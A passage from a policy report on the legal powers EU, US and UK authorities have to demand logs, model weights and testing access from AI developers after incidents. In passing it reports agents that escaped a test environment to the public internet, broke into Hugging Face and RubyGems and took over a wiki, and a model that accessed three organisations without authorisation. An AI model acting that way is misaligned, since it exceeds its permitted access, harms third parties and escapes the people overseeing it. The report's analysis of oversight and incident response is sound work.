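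Protective orders reduce the risk by limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. The magistrate judge in OpenAI's copyright case relied on a protective order and on the removal of identifying details from the logs. Judge Corley refused to seal all of Van Rootselaar's conversations but kept those with practical advice on weapons out of public view. A court can do the same with an agent's log, keeping dangerous attack code out of public view without sealing the whole log.

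The risk of punishment for violating a protective order can deter lawyers and officials from leaking material, but it does not stop thieves. In 2025, the federal judiciary acknowledged that hackers had broken into its filing system. Nobody should therefore file a model's weights with a court. A judge could instead order supervised access on the developer's premises.

### Can a court order new records or tests?

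A subpoena normally covers only existing records, so criminal investigators who want a developer to run a test would probably have to rely on the All Writs Act. This 1789 law lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers, because the company was closely connected to the matter, its help was necessary, and the burden was small.

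The government tried to go further in 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. On 16 February, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, and gave the company five business days to object. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that the order was burdensome, would endanger other customers and would force it to write code against its will. The government withdrew on 28 March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided the question. In a Brooklyn case, another magistrate judge had refused on 29 February to make Apple unlock a phone, partly because Congress had considered granting that power and had not done so.

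A developer whose own model caused an incident would have a harder time refusing than Apple did, because it would be much more closely involved in the events and because running an existing model on a specified prompt takes far less work than writing new software. An order to rebuild a dismantled test environment, or to remove safeguards the developer had never switched off, would be more like the Apple order. Prosecutors would also need a warrant or another valid court proceeding that running the model would support, because the All Writs Act does not let a court open an investigation of its own.

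## EU powers to request information and test models

US courts have not decided whether officials can force a developer to give them access to a model's weights, but EU rules now explicitly let officials request it. The rules implement the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission sets the deadline for each demand and does not need a judge's approval. However, its powers over models do not include searching a developer's offices, and it must wait at least three weeks before fining a developer that refuses.

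General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers, which the Act calls "providers". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

### Documents developers must already have

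Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation and, as the European Commission explains, give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, size, training process, training data and use of computing power. For models with systemic risk, it also covers test results. Article 55 requires developers of those models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

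An official could reasonably ask to receive this documentation by the next day, because the developer should have it ready. It would help identify a model and its safeguards, but it contains no logs and would not show which permissions an agent had during an incident.

### Requests for information

The Commission can request any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. It does not have to suspect a breach. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to make a request. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

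The Commission can probably get logs this way if it connects them to a duty in the Act. Network logs, for example, would help show whether a developer protected its systems as Article 55 requires. A list of affected accounts is a little harder to justify, because officials would mainly use it to warn people. The Commission could still argue that it cannot judge how well a developer reduced a risk without knowing who was affected.

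The company answers requests under Article 91, often through its lawyers, and the Commission cannot use the article to summon an engineer to testify. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's highest court held that a company must answer factual questions but need not admit to breaking the law. An AI developer would probably have the same protection.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out further procedural rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules provide for developers to share information in real time through an interface, with the Commission setting the method and duration. This gives the Commission a better argument for demanding live logs than US officials have under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

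The same rules could delay an urgent request, because time limits start running on the next working day. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. If the power had existed then and the Commission had sent OpenAI a request that day with a one-day limit, the limit would have started running on Monday and expired at midnight that night, after the agents' last recorded action. Officials could have telephoned over the weekend, but OpenAI would not have had to answer.

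The rules also treat a digital document as not received if it contains malware. The logs of an AI agent that has attacked another company are likely to contain attack code, so a developer could send the right file on time and still have it legally treated as not received. The Commission should agree with each developer on a safe way to transfer such files before an incident occurs.

### Testing a model and reaching its weights

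The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the answers to an Article 91 request were not enough to assess compliance. The AI Office can skip the request if it is investigating a model's systemic risk, which would save at least one round of letters in an emergency. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. Article 92 sets no minimum time for the consultation, so the Board could hold it by video call the same day.

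Article 92 gives the Commission access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, but the implementing regulation does, along with the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees, provided this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

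A developer could argue that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that is not in the AI Act. The Commission seems to have the better argument, because the Act's wording is open-ended and gives source code only as an example. No EU court appears to have ruled on this. The regulation refers to "access to model weights", which does not necessarily mean a copy. The supervised access in the standard request would be easier to defend than an order to send the files to the Commission.

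The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and can set a minimum connection speed. The developer may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. This could have helped METR, which could not query the prototype.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would stop the developer from learning what officials were looking for, but it would also remove the records most likely to show that someone had stolen the Commission's login, so the Commission would need to keep its own log.

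The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel without a selection procedure. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer in the previous 12 months. People who have recently worked with a developer may know its systems best, so the Commission should decide before an incident which of these ties it would accept.

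No Article 92 evaluation has become public. A first one might produce results in a week or two if a draft decision and experts were ready and the developer cooperated.

### Fines for late, false or missing answers

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer can be fined if it intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

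Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If a developer ignored a request due on day 5 and the Commission sent its findings on day 6, the developer could reply until at least day 27. A US court used a fine that doubled daily to force Twitter to comply, but the Commission cannot use one to force an answer about a model. Its best argument to a reluctant developer is that a quick answer will help the developer when the Commission calculates the fine.

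### Stronger powers over AI products

The EU gave the AI Office stronger powers in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The powers cover AI systems, which are products such as chatbots or agents, when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. They also cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including some systems that financial institutions provide.

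| | Request about a model (Article 91) | Access to a model (Article 92) | Request about a product (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Assessing compliance, or a request from the scientific panel | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a systemic risk | Supervision of the product, even before an investigation |
| Required contents | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, time limit, fines | The same, plus reasons and technical details | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, time limit, fines |
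| Who sets the deadline | Commission | Commission | AI Office |
| Late or missing answer | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | If the AI Office used a binding decision, a similar fine and daily payments |
| False answer | The same fine | The same fine if it amounts to refusing access | Fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff and seal its records, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. National police can help if the company obstructs the inspection, though some countries require a judge's permission first. The AI Office can order the company to keep data and to explain its AI systems. Article 91 alone does not let the office order a company to preserve data or question an engineer in person.

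The daily payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*. For the same €20 billion company:

*€20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% = about €2.7 million a day*

The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that these payments can eventually exceed the maximum fine. That would take 219 days at the full rate. The payments are still more useful in an emergency than a single large fine, because the company can stop them by answering.

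The AI Office can seek information about a product through a "simple request", which the company may ignore, or a binding decision, which it must obey. In an emergency, the Office should issue a binding decision from the start. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes probably include warning people whose safety is at risk, but might not include passing logs to the police for a prosecution.

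### What the AI Office did after July

The Commission had no formal power to demand information from OpenAI in July, because its powers over developers of general-purpose models started 12 days after the company's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over model developers start | 12 |
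| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to model developers | 34 |
| By 9 October | The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents | 80 |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies | 138 |

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the August requests went to developers of general-purpose models and asked those with systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", the term used for optional requests about products. Article 91 has no optional version, so a developer that ignored a request because of its title would have risked a fine.

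dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests about the attacks on 9 October. They concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews reported that the AI Office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The deadlines for answering are not public. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open as early as December. The Commission does not have to wait for one before demanding more information.

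OpenAI could object that the AI Act does not cover the July tests, because the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test.

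The objection is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but stronger for the research prototype, which ran most of the agents. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' escape to the public internet does not meet the Act's definition of such testing, which is a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and the exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission could also rely on this, but OpenAI could answer that testing a prototype is not putting it into service.

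The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by asking about GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's security. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Agents running on Sol and on the prototype used the same message board, so the Commission would learn a lot about the prototype from records of what the Sol agents read.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Officials would still need to request the logs separately.

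### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline in days for each type of harm.

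| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion of a link is enough, so the developer cannot wait for proof. The deadline is shorter for an infrastructure incident than for a death, which makes sense because a warning may still prevent further damage.

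The cybersecurity category seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI learned of its model's role on 20 July, as it says, its first report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the agents' last recorded action. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it.

OpenAI has been inconsistent in reporting later discoveries. It sent the Commission a serious-incident report about the German wiki that its agents had used. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event did not obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The Commission did not say when it received the report. Attacking a software repository looks at least as serious as taking over a dormant wiki, but OpenAI filed no formal report about the activity on RubyGems,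 as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. Hennis also notes that developers must consider near misses when they reassess risks, but do not have to report each one. The AI Office could therefore use Article 91 to request a developer's records of near misses, which might have included OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

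OpenAI signed the code in 2025. A developer that has not signed it must still report without undue delay but has no fixed deadline, so the Commission would have to prove that the delay was too long. The Commission could point to the code as evidence of what other developers find achievable. Non-signatories must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and access. Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission takes commitments under the code into account.

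### Faster demands in particular fields

Some other EU laws have shorter deadlines than the AI Act, but each covers only certain companies or kinds of data.

| Law | Who must answer | First incident report | Deadline for a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Evidence Regulation | Online services offered in the EU | None | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | Set by the supervisor |
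| NIS2 Directive | Cloud companies, data centres and other important services | Early warning within 24 hours | Set by the national authority |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | 72 hours | Set by the data-protection authority |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | The largest online platforms and search engines | No general duty | Set by the Commission |

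Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors and judges in one EU country order a service in another to hand over users' data for a criminal case. The service has eight hours to comply if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including from damage to critical infrastructure. Prosecutors and judges can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days. The regulation covers services that let users communicate and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations may be covered, but a developer's logs of its own tests probably are not.

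DORA would help in the case of the bank whose agent sends money to the wrong accounts. The bank would have to report quickly, and its contracts for critical functions must give it and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. EU supervisors can also question and inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the bank used Claude through Amazon, a supervisor could request any logs Amazon holds directly from Amazon.

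NIS2 covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption, which makes it more useful for early warning than CIRCIA in the United States. Authorities can demand data from the most important companies and inspect them without first suspecting a breach. The directive does not list AI developers as a category, but a developer that sells access to models over the internet might count as a cloud company. Each EU country applies NIS2 through its own law, so the details vary.

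Data-protection authorities can order a company to provide information and give them access to personal data, premises and equipment. This power covers AI companies of every size, and most agent logs contain some personal data. The power would be harder to use for a request that was mainly about a model's ability to attack computers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours, so officials should check which deadline applies.

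The DSA lets the Commission demand records, inspect premises and order explanations of algorithms. In January 2026, the Commission used it to make X keep all internal documents about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. The DSA's strongest duties apply to services that the Commission has designated, which must have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million users for ChatGPT's search feature, which is enough for designation. The Commission would still have to connect its request to the public service, and a laboratory test might be too remote from that service.

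National authorities will be able to demand full access to the documentation and training data of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They can get source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient. Providers must keep the systems' logs for at least six months, longer than the 30 days for which some developers keep prompts. But the Digital Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

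A national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information it needs about another company's model. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If the authority suspects a breach in a product that only the AI Office supervises, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Both time limits are too long for an emergency, though the AI Office can respond sooner.

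### Were these powers built for routine checks?

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers over models as an escalating sequence that begins with documents. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if these are not sufficient. This approach is workable for a regulator checking paperwork, but one dealing with an active agent would lose days.

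The law allows the Commission to move faster. Discussions are optional under both Article 91 and Article 92, and neither sets a minimum deadline. The Commission has acted quickly under the DSA. On 17 April 2024, it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide a risk assessment for TikTok Lite, an app that paid users to watch videos. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and demanded the assessment by the next day, threatening daily penalties. TikTok suspended the rewards on 24 April.

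The TikTok Lite case is good evidence that the Commission can send an urgent demand, but it is an imperfect precedent. TikTok should already have had the risk assessment, whereas someone would have to find and extract an agent's logs. The Commission also could not threaten daily penalties under Article 91. The AI Office was slower in 2026. Its requests about the July attack became public 68 days after it gained the power to send them. It may have judged that the danger had passed, so the delay does not show how it would handle an active incident.

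An Article 91 request could plausibly produce documents and a first set of logs in two to five working days if the AI Office had a template and the developer cooperated. Even then, the AI Office would need staff on duty at weekends to make good use of that time.

### Developers outside the EU

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most general-purpose model developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documentation and can answer the Commission, so the Commission doesn't have to serve a demand abroad. But the representative may not have access to logs, so the Commission should also have the phone number of someone at headquarters who does.

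Inspections under Article 75a cover only premises in the EU, but a US developer's engineers and test logs may be in California. Officials could ask staff in a Dublin office to retrieve the data. In 2024, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend an order requiring European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to provide emails stored in China. That was an interim ruling under a different law, but it suggests that companies cannot always refuse to provide data because it is stored abroad.

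If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it may prevent an American company from giving users' messages to a foreign authority. The Commission should ask separately for records that contain no users' messages, such as logs of internal tests, so that a dispute over the Act does not delay them.

A fine works best against a company with customers or assets in the EU, because courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce it. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek 20 days to explain how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Two days after its request, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but it still did not have the information it had asked for.

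## UK information notices and related powers

No UK statute lets the government demand a developer's logs, or access to its models, just because an AI incident has happened. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no compulsory powers. It relies on the goodwill of the leading developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). If a developer refused to cooperate, officials would have to use a law written for another purpose, such as data protection, online safety, banking, company takeovers or surveillance. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could add a power aimed at AI companies, but it was still before Parliament in late November 2026.

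### What depends on agreement

Ministers had to negotiate for the Institute's access to the most powerful models before release because they had no power to require it. The AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to retain this access (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). By then the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

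Giving access before release also doesn't oblige a developer to send logs after an incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. The ten gaps it listed in the UK's framework include having no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

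Narayan also announced plans for a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Unless Parliament gives the team its own powers, it will need a regulator or the police to obtain logs a developer withholds.

### The powers that already exist

| Power | Trigger | Shortest deadline | How to challenge it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's information notice | Checking compliance with data-protection law, or a suspected breach | 24 hours | Tribunal appeal, or a court application against the urgency | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
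| Information Commissioner's assessment notice | Checking compliance | 7 days, or immediately for a suspected breach | The same | The same |
| Ofcom's information notice | Ofcom's online safety work | None fixed, but 7 days for remote viewing | Judicial review, or an appeal against a fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Financial regulators' demand | Supervising a financial firm | Immediately | Judicial review | Punishment for contempt of court |
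| National Security and Investment Act notice | Examining an acquisition | None fixed | Judicial review | Two years in prison, or £30,000 plus £15,000 a day |
| Interception warrant | National security or serious crime | On service | Complaint to a special tribunal | Two years in prison |

Where the table gives a sum and a percentage, the higher figure applies.

### The Information Commissioner's 24-hour notice

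The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, can send an information notice under the Data Protection Act 2018 to an organisation that handles personal data, or to anyone when investigating a suspected breach. The recipient normally has at least 28 days to respond, because that is the time allowed for an appeal, and an appeal suspends the notice.

If the Commissioner needs the information urgently and explains why, the minimum time to respond falls to 24 hours. The company can ask a court to remove the notice's urgent status or allow more time, but the deadline stands unless the court changes it.

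Parliament added this route after the Commissioner had to wait for a warrant to search the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data. She announced on 19 March 2018 that she would seek the warrant, and a judge granted it on the evening of 23 March, so the company had four days' public warning.

An assessment notice lets the Commissioner's staff enter premises, inspect equipment, copy documents, interview employees and watch the company process personal data. The Commissioner can demand immediate entry on reasonable suspicion of a breach. A company that has received an information notice or an assessment notice commits a crime if it destroys or hides information to keep it from the Commissioner, so either notice also works as a demand to preserve the records it covers.

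Most agent trajectories and lists of affected accounts contain some personal data, so the Commissioner could often justify asking for them. Access to the weights is less certain. The Commissioner's staff could probably watch a model handle personal data to check for leaks, but testing its hacking ability would have little to do with data protection.

If the company refuses, the Commissioner can ask a court to order it to answer. In an emergency, that would be more useful than a fine, because the Commissioner must allow at least 21 days for objections before imposing one.

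### Ofcom's tests and remote viewing

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand information it needs for its work under the Act from online services and from anyone else who appears to hold it. It can also require a company to perform tests and to generate information that does not yet exist.

Ofcom can require a service, with at least seven days' notice, to let Ofcom staff remotely watch an algorithm operate or see the results of a test in real time. This is the clearest UK power to observe a model running. Ofcom could specify the prompts and watch the answers, which would serve much of the purpose of supervised access to the weights. If Ofcom needed results sooner, it would have to order the company to run the test and send the output.

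The Act covers services where users share content with one another and services that search several websites. A chatbot that does neither could fall outside it, and the logs of an internal test almost certainly would. In January 2026, Ofcom investigated X over sexual images made by its chatbot Grok, but said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created such images. In February, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so officials should check the Act's current scope. Even with that change, the Act would not cover a model's escape from a laboratory.

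The Grok case also shows that Ofcom can act quickly. It contacted X on Monday 5 January and demanded an explanation by that Friday, and X replied in time. But the American online forum 4chan ignored a formal notice that Ofcom sent in April 2025. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in a US court.

### Banks, takeovers and surveillance

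The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a firm they supervise to produce records within a reasonable period. An official with written authorisation can require the firm to produce them "without delay". For the bank whose agent sends payments to the wrong accounts, this would be the fastest way in the UK to get the bank's own logs.

The Prudential Regulation Authority can also demand information from any company that provides a service to a supervised firm, which could include the model's developer, if the information is relevant to the stability of the financial system. One bank's mistaken payments might not threaten stability, but the same fault at several large banks could. The Treasury can designate technology suppliers as "critical third parties", which brings them under the regulators' direct supervision. It had designated none by January 2026,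 a year after the regime began.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine acquisitions that could threaten national security. Ministers can issue notices requiring people to provide documents or give evidence, but only to carry out their functions under the Act. These notices would be useful if a foreign company bought a developer or licensed its model, because the Act covers valuable information as well as companies. They would probably not help after a theft of weights, because the Act concerns people who acquire a right or interest in an asset, and a thief does not acquire one by stealing it.

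The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and data about them. Its definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, or between things, so it covers prompts more clearly than the US Stored Communications Act does. Normally, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve an interception warrant. In an urgent case, the minister can approve it first, and the commissioner must decide within three working days.

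Interception warrants apply to companies that provide telecommunications services to people in the UK, and chatbots may count as such services because the category is broad. Officials could use a warrant to monitor a criminal's conversations with a model as they happen, but it would be a poor way to obtain a developer's test records or question its engineers.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

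The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. The Bill was therefore not yet law, and its wording could still change.

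The Bill would expand the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already apply to energy, transport, health, water and some digital services. It would add data centres, companies that control large electricity loads, and large and medium providers of outsourced IT support. It would apply to those that serve the UK even if they are established elsewhere, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

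Training an AI model would not by itself bring a company under these rules. A developer could come under them in four other ways:

- **It runs a data centre in the UK.** As introduced, the Bill covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the company uses the site only for itself. A developer that rents space in someone else's building would not be the operator.
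- **It provides a covered digital service.** Selling access to models over the internet might count as cloud computing, which the 2018 regulations already cover. An agent that manages a customer's computers might make its supplier a managed service provider. In a Lords debate in July, recorded by Westminster Brief, the government justified covering these providers by their deep access to customers' systems.
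- **A regulator designates it as a critical supplier.** This could apply to a developer whose model an energy company depends on. But the regulator has to hear the supplier's objections first, so it should make the designation before an incident.
- **New regulations cover it as an AI company.** The government tabled a clause for this purpose on 19 October 2026.

According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that clause would leave the government largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, test its products or make it run its own tests. An investigator would want these powers, but they would not be available as soon as the Bill became law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

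Covered organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Cloud companies, managed service providers and data-centre operators would then have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed. Identifying them would produce much of the list of affected systems in the standard request. According to Business Quarter, an incident that compromised a system would count even if no service had stopped yet.

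The shorter deadline could make a real difference. If a 24-hour duty had covered the security incident OpenAI opened on 5 July, the first notice would have been due about 105 hours before the agents started extracting data from Hugging Face, compared with about 57 hours under CIRCIA's 72-hour duty. But the British rules would probably not have covered a research network in California.

Regulators can already send information notices to organisations covered by the 2018 regulations, and the Bill would let them send notices to the organisations it adds. The regulator sets the deadline for responding. As introduced, the Bill sets maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches.

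A separate part of the Bill would let ministers give directions, for example to isolate a dangerous system. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes this power as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". The fine for disobeying a direction could reach 10% of turnover. Ministers could use the power to make a British hospital disconnect an agent, but not to order an unregulated developer to stop running the agent.

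### When the logs are in California

Suppose a US developer is testing an agent in California, and the agent breaks into an English hospital trust's booking system and cancels appointments. The developer has a subsidiary in London, but its logs are in the United States. The hospital's records show where the attack came from, and officials have identified the developer.

| Authority | Does it have a lawful reason to ask? | Whom would its demand bind? | What if the company refuses? |
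|---|---|---|---|
| Health-sector cyber regulator | Only for the hospital's records | The hospital | It would need help from another authority |
| Information Commissioner | Yes, if patients' data may be at risk | The subsidiary, and possibly the parent | A court order in London, or help from a US agency |
| Ofcom and financial regulators | No | Nobody in this case | No power to enforce |
| National Crime Agency | Yes, if it suspects a crime | People at premises it can search in the UK | Seizure in London, or a request to US authorities |
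| AI Security Institute | It can ask, but has no legal power | Nobody | Nothing |

The Commissioner would have the best civil route to the evidence. The Commissioner would need only to suspect that the hospital had failed to protect its patients' data to send a notice to another company that held evidence. The London subsidiary would have to supply what it had within 24 hours.

The subsidiary might reply that it had no access to its parent's test logs. Sending a notice to the parent would then lead to a dispute about jurisdiction. In *R (KBR) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court held that British fraud investigators could not use a general power to make a US company with no business in the UK produce documents held abroad. A developer that offers its service in Britain has closer links to the country, but it could argue that a test in California is not part of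 that service.

Disputes over the Information Commissioner's jurisdiction can last for years. In May 2022, the Commissioner fined the US facial-recognition company Clearview AI more than £7.5 million. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back.

The National Crime Agency could investigate the attack under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person can commit one offence under the Act by being reckless about damaging a system, but only if they know that the access is unauthorised. If nobody at the developer knew what the agent was doing, investigators might struggle to show that anyone had committed a crime. With a warrant for the London office, police could require data accessible from computers there, which might include the Californian logs. Courts have not clearly settled how far this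 power extends to data stored abroad, so the developer might contest it.

A British fine or court order is easiest to enforce against a company with staff and assets in the UK. Enforcing one in California requires help from a US agency or court, which could take weeks. A 2006 US law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue civil investigative demands on behalf of a foreign agency that is investigating conduct similar to what the FTC polices. The British authority could also ask a US federal court to order the company to provide evidence for foreign proceedings, though the judge may refuse.

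It might be quicker for the FBI to open its own investigation and share the results. Meanwhile, British police can ask their American counterparts to have the logs preserved, using the 24-hour contact points under the Convention on Cybercrime. Telecompaper reports that the Bill would allow information to be shared overseas only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The United States belongs to the alliance, so British regulators could still send the hospital's evidence there.

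### What the UK-US data agreement adds

The UK-US Data Access Agreement, in force since October 2022, removes US legal barriers that would otherwise stop an American provider from giving users' messages directly to British investigators. A British order, such as an overseas production order from a judge, compels the provider to hand them over. The provider normally has seven days to comply with an overseas production order, but the judge can set a shorter time.

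The agreement covers serious crime, meaning offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It applies to messages, stored files and account records that a provider holds for its users. The US Justice Department told Congress that the UK had made more than 20,000 requests under it by October 2024, nearly all for live interception.

The agreement would be of little use in the hospital case. Britain may not use it to target US companies, US citizens or anyone located in the United States, and the target here would be the developer. The logs of the developer's own tests would also fall outside the agreement, because the developer does not hold them for a user. The agreement has no provision for testing weights or questioning engineers.

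If a British customer had used the developer's agent to attack the hospital, investigators could obtain that customer's prompts and the agent's stored actions, perhaps within days. If the customer were in Texas, the investigators would have to go back to the US authorities. A provider can object to an order, and the US government can block the use of the agreement for that order.

### Should Britain create an emergency power?

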